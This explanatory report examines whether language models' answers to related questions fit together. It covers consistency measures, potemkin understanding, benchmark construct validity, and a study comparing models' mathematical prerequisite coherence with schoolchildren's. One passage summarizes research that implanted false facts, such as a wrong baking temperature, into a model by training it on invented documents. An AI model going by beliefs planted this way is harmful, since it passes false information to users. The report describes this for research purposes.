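# Coherent knowledge in language models, and why good test results may not carry over to varied use

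## What it means for a model's knowledge to be coherent

A language model's knowledge is coherent to the degree that its answers to related questions fit together. A model may pass a difficult exam and then fail a basic question that the exam takes for granted, or give two answers in separate conversations that cannot both be true. Ordinary test scores do not reveal these mismatches because they count each answer separately. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed ways to look for them, some borrowed from research on how students learn. The mismatches matter because people choose a model partly by its test scores and then trust it with work that no test included.

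### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

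Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers give the model the opening of a passage and slightly adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. They repeat this across much of the text on the internet. In post-training, they reward the kinds of response they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the reward can be based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the result is correct. Developers also train some models, known as reasoning models, to write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

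Neither phase, in its usual form, compares a model's answers to two different questions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI whose training does penalize inconsistent probabilities, and notes that current frontier models get no such training, so any coherence they have is a by-product of training for other things. There is some reason to expect such coherence, since true statements agree with one another and a model that predicts mostly true text well may come to reflect what the text is about. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, describes the result as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", which operate alongside shallower statistical shortcuts. How far such hypotheses go has to be tested. The same article reports a model that gave usable driving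 routes through Manhattan although its internal map contained streets that do not exist.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, which researchers use to score and compare models. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each, and MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems with open answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A program can mark the answers against a key, so accuracy is easy to compute and reproduce, and researchers don't have to decide how the questions relate to each other. But the score doesn't show which questions the model got right. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) object in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* that this scoring treats knowledge as a flat collection of unrelated items.

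### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose ten mathematics questions form a chain in which each question depends on all the earlier ones. Model A answers the first eight correctly and misses the last two. Model B misses the second and fifth but answers the rest correctly, including the tenth.

Models A and B both score 80% on a set of ten questions, each of which relies on the ones before it. Model A gets the first eight right, like a student who has worked through eight chapters of a textbook. Model B's knowledge is harder to describe, because it solves the hardest problem but fails two that the solution relies on. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight of the ten questions right, and only Model A's is consistent with how the questions build on each other.

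Cui and colleagues base their formal account of coherence on knowledge space theory, a mathematical framework that Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in the 1980s to describe what students have learned. A learner's knowledge state is the set of questions or concepts they have mastered. A state is valid only if it includes everything that each of its items depends on. The chain of ten questions has 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers but only eleven valid states: none correct, the first only, the first two, and so on up to all ten.

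Real learners make careless mistakes and guess, so it is more useful to measure how coherent their answers are than to label them valid or invalid. Cui and colleagues use the prerequisite satisfaction ratio (PSR), which is the share of the prerequisites for a learner's correct answers that the learner also answered correctly. Model A's correct answers have 28 prerequisites, counting a question again each time a later one relies on it, and Model A got all 28 right. Model B got 28 out of 40 right, or 70%, which is lower than its overall score. Seeing Model B solve the tenth question gives no reason to be more confident that it can solve the second.

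They argue that an order of learning worked out for people should also apply to a model because, in mathematics, the order belongs to the subject. If a model fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3, they argue, it probably did not work out the product and may have matched a familiar pattern. The argument is strongest where one operation consists of repeating another, and weaker where a curriculum puts one topic before another for convenience. A single missed question can also be a one-off error, so Model B's two misses would be weak evidence on their own, but stronger if it kept missing questions of the same kind.

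### Accuracy, consistency, stability and coherence

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of "consistency"; some of the definitions in use contradict one another. "Self-consistency" is even more ambiguous. It can mean a technique in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen, the stability of a model's explanations, or a model's agreement with its own earlier work when it checks that work. The table defines the terms used in the rest of this report.

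| Property | What the tester varies | What counts as success | Does the tester need the right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nothing; each question comes up once | The answer matches the key | Yes |
| Consistency across wordings | The wording or context, but not the meaning | The answer stays the same | No |
| Sampling stability | Nothing; the same prompt runs again | The answer stays the same | No |
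| Coherence | The question, within a related group | The answers can all be true together, or they respect the order in which the subject builds up | Only for the order |

"Consistency" can refer to whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded or when its answer is resampled. Coherence concerns whether its answers to different questions fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If a model puts the chance of "even" at 70% and the chance of "odd" at 60%, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the number of stars, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

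A model can be accurate but unstable. Most systems choose each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that at a temperature of zero the output should, in theory, always be the same. Above zero, a model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running every task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the stability score is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. A model that always gets the same eight questions right and the same two wrong scores 1, because a task it fails every time counts as perfectly stable. A model that gets every question right on 80% of its runs scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but a user could learn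 to avoid the two questions the first model gets wrong, while the second model could fail on any question.

A model's answers can become more consistent without any change in what it knows. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, engineers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and so changes how it rounds them. Once the engineers corrected for this, all 1,000 texts were identical. It also matters whether a tester compares wording or meaning, since Queens is part of New York City and both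 answers are correct.

A model that answers one prompt the same way every time may still fail when the prompt is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A system that handles only one of these wordings is not ready for real customers, even if it handles that one consistently.

A model can give the same false answer consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as one where the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. Reasoning may make wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model were the same was 61% without reasoning and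 74% with it.

A model can answer questions accurately and still be incoherent. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had models rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve the rewritten version. A model could answer the original correctly, rewrite it, and then pick one of the options it had just ruled out. The two outputs are then inconsistent, whether the error was in the rewriting or the solving. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

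A model's knowledge can be coherent but false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The tests went beyond asking for the temperature and included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way often used the false facts in such tasks. However, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when the researchers asked for a critique of a text containing it.

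Sensitivity to wording and incoherence can also occur separately. Potash asked seven models for a probability directly and for the components needed to calculate it, using three wordings for some items. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap between the direct and calculated probabilities varied relatively little with the wording, but a lasting gap of roughly seven percentage points remained for probabilities near a half. For GLM 5.3, the gap varied much more, and Potash could not distinguish what remained from zero. The margins of error for the two models overlap, so the comparison illustrates the distinction better than it ranks the models.

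*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) argues that accuracy implies consistency, though not the reverse. This is true of perfect accuracy over every wording and every run, because true answers to one question cannot contradict each other. But a benchmark score covers only one list of questions, usually in one wording, so a model that scores 80% could still get many other questions or wordings wrong.

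### What "knowledge" means here, and the question it raises

"Knowledge" here means what a model can reliably do with a fact or concept, so a single correct answer is not enough to credit a model with knowing a concept. Whether a model also understands anything is a separate dispute. Some critics hold that a program built to predict text cannot really know things. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, because evolution selected people for reproduction and they still track the truth in many matters. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, warn against taking fluent language as proof of thought, a habit that comes from dealing with other people. The definition by reliable use is compatible with both positions.

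The central question is whether success on one set of questions predicts success on others that need the same knowledge. This is easy to answer when both sets are drawn at random from the same large pool, because a model that scores 80% on one will probably score about 80% on the other. But people who use a model ask questions from outside the pool, phrased in their own words, mixed with details that no examiner thought of, and often several steps removed from anything on the test.

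Examiners of people have the same problem, but they use short tests because they assume that nobody could answer a few well-chosen questions without understanding the concept. For a model, we need separate evidence that success on tested questions carries over to untested ones. Coherence would provide some, because if a model's answers are consistent with each other in the way Model A's are, success on the eighth question is a reason to rely on it for the first seven. Coherent answers can still be false, since a model that has thoroughly absorbed the wrong baking temperature will probably get the oven software wrong too.

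## Why a test that works for people may not work for models

Examiners can keep exams short because learners misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal argument about when an exam written for people is also a valid test of a language model.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

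In their framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as those that decide whether a poem is a haiku. The year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a fact but not a concept, because no general rule comes with it. Let X be the set of all pieces of text ("strings") relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels every string in X as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations people could have, which includes f* and every human misunderstanding. F_l is the set of interpretations language models could have.

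Nobody can check a student's interpretation against f* on every string, so an examiner picks a few. A keystone set is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of them must be f* itself. So a person who answers all of these questions correctly must understand the concept.

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose that people misunderstand this rule in only three ways. Some remember the pattern as 5-8-5 (the paper's example), some accept any three-line poem, and some accept any 17-syllable poem. The table shows which of four poems count as haiku under each interpretation, and under one more misunderstanding that no person has.

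| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-5-6 poem | 5-7-6 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Human: only 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Human: any three lines | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| Human: any 17 syllables | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Model only: 5-7-5 or 5-7-6 | valid | invalid | invalid | valid |

The 5-7-5 poem and the 6-5-6 poem together form a keystone set. A person who remembers 5-8-5 will wrongly reject the first, and people with either of the other two misunderstandings will wrongly accept the second. Anyone who judges both correctly must have the right rule.

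The model in the last row also judges both poems correctly, but it is wrong about the 5-7-6 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone set but differs from it somewhere else. Each string on which they differ is a potemkin.

Their main result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. A model that passes has an interpretation in F_l, and therefore in F_h, that agrees with f* on the keystone set. By the definition of a keystone set, that interpretation is f*. The proof would work with the slightly weaker assumption that every misunderstanding a model could have is also a human one, even if people have some that models lack.

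Adding the 5-7-6 poem to the test would catch this model, but not another that wrongly accepts 5-7-4. If models could misunderstand a concept in any way, only a test covering all of X would be safe, because a model could be wrong about the one string the examiner left out. How much we can learn from a short test therefore depends on how varied models' misunderstandings are, and only experiments can settle that. Mancoridis and colleagues found that seven models from 2024 and early 2025 usually defined concepts correctly but often misapplied them.

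### What a score still predicts

Even if a model has many potemkins, its score on a random sample from a pool of questions estimates how it would do on the rest of the pool. More questions make the estimate more precise. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

This guarantee is statistical and does not depend on understanding, but it holds only if the model has not already seen the questions. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists earlier exposure to the questions, known as contamination, among the reasons scores can be misleadingly high.

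The guarantee also applies only to questions from the pool. If a haiku test drew all its questions from 5-7-5 and 6-5-6 poems, the model in the last row of the table would score 100% on every new sample, and its mistake about 5-7-6 poems would never appear.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

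A good score on legal questions likewise fits several descriptions, such as "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three fit the results on every test question, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them. Adding more questions from the same template, however many, may not show which description is right. Reynolds recommends testing on the intended kind of work, deliberately varying the features that might matter, and repeating the test in new settings.

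### Do people fit the assumption?

The claim about people is an idealization, since students can pass exams by memorizing definitions and standard problems. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough. We might doubt that a student who can state the quadratic formula understands it until we have seen the student apply it a few times. They simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct judgments about examples, and tested whether models that passed could answer ten more such questions. The larger sets helped only modestly. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people might also fail these tasks by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people on the same tasks would have been a stronger answer.

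Arithmetic is a case where human knowledge fails to carry over. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) studied children in the Indian cities of Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of the 1,436 working children surveyed did complex calculations effectively in their market jobs. Schoolchildren were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Esther Duflo, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the working children did worse when a problem became abstract.

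So a school arithmetic test is not a keystone set for arithmetic in general, even for people. This weakens the contrast between people and models but does not remove it. An examiner who knows about the gap between school and market arithmetic can add a market problem to the test, but examiners know much less about where to look for the gaps in a model.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' mistakes with students' on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When Llama and Qwen models got a question wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched about 33% of the time. These models clearly share some of the students' tendencies. But good wrong options are written to reflect the mistakes students make, so this format can reveal few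 mistakes that no student would make. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

### When a wrong answer is misleading

A test can also underrate a model. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, and *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. There, performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student can be competent and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but rarely to excuse its failures.

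Grammar tests are one example. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences without asking anything. The second method often gives better results, because the model does not also have to interpret an instruction and reply in the right format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that extra demands like these lowered scores on four kinds of task, especially for smaller models with less training data.

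Comparisons between models and people can be misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* calls comparisons that equalize such conditions "species-fair".

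Recent models do much better when they have time to reason. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements about a line of 4 to 1,024 people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one named person was in front of another. GPT-5.4 answered 77% of the questions correctly without reasoning first and 99.9% with high reasoning effort, so the first score understates what the model can do.

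More reasoning still did not remove every failure. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94% on the original statements and 65% on an equivalent version that included reversed statements such as "Bob is behind Amy". Jiang and Zhai define competence as being right on every problem the same rule covers, at any size and in any equivalent wording. No finite test can prove competence in this sense, though it can disprove it.

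That standard is very demanding, and few people would meet it with a thousand names. The definition of potemkin understanding is just as strict, because a single misjudged string counts as a potemkin. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that unless capabilities are all-or-nothing, a failure doesn't prove that a capability is absent. If capabilities come in degrees, it is more useful to know how often and in what circumstances a model misapplies a concept than to know that it sometimes does.

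One way to tell missing competence from poor performance is to give the model help and see whether the errors go away. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) applied this method to stories about what characters believe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. When the model was reminded of the character's mental state, its score for predicting behavior rose to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using information that the model could already supply. The remaining errors could mean that the model lacks some ability, or that the researchers did not find the right kind of help. People who use the model without the reminder still get the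 performance that scored 28.9%.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to show that a questionnaire measures the trait it is meant to measure, which they call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for a benchmark as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the benchmark targets. For the paper, a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

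About 38% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took material from human exams or other existing sources, which can bring in assumptions that hold only for people. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would not predict how it handles the same problems with larger numbers.

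Psychologists also have a statistical check for measurement invariance, a property that resembles the assumption F_l = F_h. A test has this property if its questions measure the same thing in two groups, such as speakers of different languages. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that researchers must check for it before they interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's. Personality questionnaires have failed the check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The models' answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where a standard measure of internal consistency looked acceptable.

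Another approach is to compare benchmarks with each other. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in similar orders, and those rankings should look less like the rankings from a knowledge benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were in the main analysis. The rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark were often as similar as those from two benchmarks of the same kind. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared target concept did. One widely reported test of social bias describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks questions like "Who is strong?", where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Models' accuracy on this test tracked their scores on reasoning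 benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model can fail such a question through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice.

These correlations do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which would make most rankings look alike whatever the benchmarks measured. Kearns found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from scores often measure model size instead. A method that accounted for size separately predicted scores better on benchmarks left out of the analysis.

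## Comparing models with students on the order of mathematical knowledge

To check whether a model that solves an advanced problem also knows the basics underneath it, a tester has to know which questions depend on which others. Comparing benchmarks with each other isn't enough. Education researchers have spent decades working out these dependencies for school mathematics, and Cui and colleagues used their theory to compare eight language models with more than 18,000 Chinese schoolchildren. The study found the children much more coherent than the models, but part of the difference may come from how it pooled and marked the answers.

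### Knowledge Space Theory

Doignon and Falmagne (2015) explain in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* that they proposed the theory in 1985 because they were dissatisfied with exam scores. A test such as the American SAT places a student in one of a few dozen ordered categories, which they considered far too coarse. They wanted an assessment to identify exactly which types of problem a student has mastered. They call each type an item. For example, solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients is an item, and x² − x − 12 = 0 is one instance of it.

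A knowledge structure consists of a set of items, Q, and a collection of subsets of Q, called knowledge states. The collection must include the empty set, for a student who knows nothing, and Q itself. The simplest way to choose the other states is to start from an order of prerequisites. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026), which applies the framework to recommending places to visit, gives the usual definition, in which item q comes before item r if mastering r implies having mastered q. A state that contains r must then also contain q.

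Doignon and Falmagne list ten items from beginning algebra, ranging from adding integers to solving word problems with systems of equations. Only 34 of the 1,024 possible combinations are knowledge states, meaning sets of items that could be exactly what a student has mastered. A full course has as many as 650 items and many millions of states, but 25 to 35 questions are enough to identify a student's state because each answer is evidence about many other items. Millions of students have used ALEKS, teaching software that works this way.

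The theory allows more orders of learning than a single chain of questions does. Once children can add, some may learn to subtract next and others to multiply. Both groups are in valid states, although neither knows everything the other knows. There can also be several routes to the same item. In one of Doignon and Falmagne's examples with four items, every state that contains d also contains a and at least one of b and c. A student therefore needs a and either b or c before learning d. A plain list of prerequisites cannot express this, because neither b nor c is required on its own.

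Students also make careless mistakes and guess, so the standard probabilistic version of the theory gives each item two error rates: the chance that a student who has mastered the item gets it wrong, and the chance that a student who has not mastered it gets it right. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each knowledge state from a student's answers.

Model B missed the second and fifth questions in a chain of ten. Suppose that slips have a 10% chance, lucky guesses 5%, and all states are equally likely beforehand. If Model B had mastered all ten questions, the chance of exactly these answers would be 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.43%. The next best explanation, that it had mastered only the first nine and guessed the tenth, is 18 times less likely. The theory's own method therefore leads to the surprising conclusion that Model B probably knew everything and slipped twice.

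### How Cui and colleagues built the comparison

The student answers come from *XES3G5M* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset from a Chinese online learning platform. It contains 5.5 million answers that 18,066 third-graders gave to 7,652 mathematics questions, some in class and some as homework. It includes only children with more than 200 answers, and nearly all the records cover more than a year. The average child gave about 300 answers, enough to cover only 4% of the questions.

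The platform sorts its questions into a tree of concepts, but most of the branches group problems by type and don't show what a child must learn first. For example, one branch leads from word problems to the "chicken and rabbit" puzzle, in which a child works out how many of each animal are in a cage from the number of heads and legs, and then to a method for solving it.

Cui and colleagues took the order from New York State instead. They used 480 descriptions of what pupils should learn and the links between them. For example, the New York State Education Department's *New York State Next Generation Mathematics Learning Standards* (2017) link a first-grade skill, adding three whole numbers with a total of up to 20, to a second-grade skill, adding up to four two-digit numbers. The department recommends the links to teachers who want to understand how the content progresses.

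Cui and colleagues then gave a language model each question, its solution and the list of concepts, and told it to choose the concepts needed to solve the question. If one concept comes before another in the New York links, a question on the earlier concept counts as a prerequisite of a question on the later one. The researchers discarded questions with no matching concept and worked with 4,118 questions. Questions with prerequisites had an average of 16.43.

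In a check of 400 questions, the model had tagged 317 (79.3%) correctly. Its mistakes were often near misses. It tagged a question about sharing eight boxes of 40 apples among four classes as multiplication and division within 100, although 8 × 40 is 320. Another question asked how many trees fit along a 24-meter road at 4-meter intervals with none at either end. The model tagged it as measuring length in equal units, though the hard part is counting the gaps.

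The tagger did worse on 325 example problems from the New York standards. It chose the right concept for 192, a wrong one for 74 and none for 59. Missing tags hide real prerequisites, and wrong tags create false ones.

The platform's own labels might not have been better. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Sachan (2024), in *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, asked seven experts to compare labels for 100 of the platform's questions. The experts preferred the platform's labels to those written by language models only 5% of the time. However, those models could write any label, which is easier than finding the right one in a list of 480.

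### What the study found

Cui and colleagues calculate the PSR, the share of prerequisites met, in two ways. Micro-PSR pools all the prerequisites, so questions with more prerequisites count for more, while macro-PSR weights every question equally. On the chain of ten questions, Model A scores 1.0 on both, and Model B has a micro-PSR of 0.70 and a macro-PSR of 0.67. Model B correctly answered seven questions that have prerequisites, but it missed at least one prerequisite of each.

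The table gives the results for the students and the eight models. The difference column is micro-PSR minus accuracy.

| Learner | Accuracy | Micro-PSR | Difference | Correct answers with every prerequisite met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 0.140 | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.014 | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.012 | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.013 | 25.4% |
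| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.057 | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.074 | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 0.079 | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.082 | 8.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more questions correctly than the students did, but it more often got the prerequisites of those questions wrong. Only Qwen3-80B matched the students' micro-PSR, and it needed much higher accuracy than theirs to do so.

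The last column is a strict measure, because missing even one of many prerequisites counts as a failure. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 16 prerequisites right would get them all right only 44% of the time. If the requirement is lowered to at least 80% of the prerequisites, the best model is much closer to the students. This requirement was met for 96% of the students' correct answers, 92% of Qwen3-80B's and 72% of Claude's.

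Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the questions whose tags they had confirmed. Students met every prerequisite for 81.6% of their correct answers, compared with 55.7% for Qwen3-80B and 28.1% for Claude. The gap between the students and the best model was 26 percentage points, close to the 25 points in the full set, so wrong tags probably don't explain it.

The smaller set is less informative about individual models. It has only 317 questions, so each model's share of questions with all prerequisites met has a margin of error of at least five points. That share fell for six of the eight models, even though the questions have fewer prerequisites (7.69 on average), which should make it easier to meet them all.

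### Do the models' errors follow the order of the subject?

If a learner's mistakes had nothing to do with the order of the subject, solving the tenth question would be no evidence that the learner could solve the second, and PSR should roughly equal accuracy. In the table, the four most accurate models come close to this, with PSR only about one point above accuracy. The gap is six to eight points for the weaker models and 14 for the students.

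Accuracy is only a rough baseline for PSR. Prerequisites are often easier than the average question, so PSR could exceed accuracy even if a learner's answers were unconnected. Accuracy on the prerequisite questions alone would be a better baseline. When a model is very accurate, its PSR also can't exceed its accuracy by much. Qwen3-80B's PSR could have been at most 7.5 points above its accuracy and was 1.4 points above, which is 19% of the possible difference. The figure is 6% for Claude and 69% for the students.

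In an earlier experiment, *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern using a stricter kind of prerequisite. They built pairs of problems in which solving the hard one requires everything needed for the easy one and something more. In one pair, the easy problem is to find how many bedrooms John has if he has two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard problem is to find how many windows there are if each of those bedrooms has two.

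They sampled answers repeatedly to estimate P(a), a model's chance of solving the easy problem in a pair, and P(b), its chance of solving the hard one. Their consistency score is the sum of P(a) × P(b) over all pairs, divided by the sum of P(b). It estimates how often a model that has solved the hard problem also solves the easy one. If P(a) were the same for every pair, the score would equal the model's accuracy on the easy problems.

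On 298 pairs of mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B solved 34.3% of the easy ones but had a consistency score of 57.9%. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.2% of the easy ones, with a consistency score of 96.8%, and Claude 3 Opus solved 96.5%, with a consistency score of 96.6%. Llama 2 7B mostly failed on problems that were beyond its ability. The two stronger models made few errors on the easy problems, and those errors had little to do with which hard problems they could solve.

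Yang and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's failures came from misreading the question or being distracted by irrelevant details. A model can make these errors and still be able to multiply, but because of them, watching GPT-4 Turbo solve the window problem gives a user hardly any reason to trust it with the bedroom problem beyond its high general accuracy on such problems. Yang and colleagues assumed that people would score 100% apart from careless mistakes, but they did not test any people.

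### Comparing a group of children with one run of a model

Some of the students' advantage may come from averaging. In one part of the study, Cui and colleagues grouped the children by ability (low, medium or high). They counted a question as part of a group's knowledge state if the group's average accuracy on it was above 50%. This removes individual children's slips, while the results from a single run of a model include all of its slips.

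The effect can be large. If 100 children each had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, with errors falling at random, each child's PSR would be about 0.80. But most of them would almost certainly get each question right, so the group as a whole would appear to have mastered everything, with a PSR of 1.0.

The students' PSR figures also appear to come from pooled answers. A child who had seen only one prerequisite of a question and missed it would have a PSR of zero for that question. This should happen fairly often if each child saw about 4% of the questions. Yet the students' PSR was below 0.2 for fewer than 0.01% of their correct answers, which is hard to explain unless the figures combine many children. If they do, the PSR of 0.936 describes what most children can do, while the accuracy of 0.796 describes an average child. The 14-point difference would then be weak evidence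 of how coherent any one child's knowledge is.

A fairer test would run each model many times and take the majority answer, or calculate PSR separately for each child. Separate calculations would be difficult with the public data because, according to the download page for *XES3G5M*, the released files contain student records cut at different points, which makes the originals hard to rebuild. Children also learn during the year. A child might miss a basic question in the fall and solve an advanced one in the spring, which would make the child's knowledge look less coherent than it is.

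### Does Claude really fail 16% of third-grade questions?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84% of the questions correctly, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model on third-grade mathematics. Claude 3 Opus, a much older model from the same company, solved 96.5% of Yang and colleagues' easy problems. The two question sets differ, and the Chinese one includes puzzles such as deciding whether a figure can be drawn in one stroke, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether the answers were marked correctly.

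The translation of the questions is one possible cause. Cui and colleagues used the English translation that Seo, Ryu and colleagues (2026) made with GPT-5-nano in *Behavior-Aware Item Modeling via Dynamic Procedural Solution Representations for Knowledge Tracing*. They found image file names among some answer options and corrected these by hand. Missing images could be another cause. Liu and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, note that some questions make no sense without their images, so any that remained in a text-only test would be impossible to answer.

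Answer matching matters because about 80% of the original questions are fill-in-the-blank. One question is when two cars will meet on a road. "13:00", "1 p.m." and "five hours after the first car leaves" are all correct, but a marking program may accept only one of them.

Qwen3-80B got 92.5% of the questions right, so at most 7.5% are too faulty for any model to get right. Those would account for less than half of Claude's errors. (The share of faulty questions could be higher if the published answers, including any wrong ones, were in Qwen3-80B's training data.) The remaining errors could be Claude's own mistakes or correct answers in a form that the marking program rejected. Reading a few hundred of the rejected answers would settle this. Ozyurt and colleagues also released an English version of the questions, so researchers could run the same models on both translations and on the Chinese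 original.

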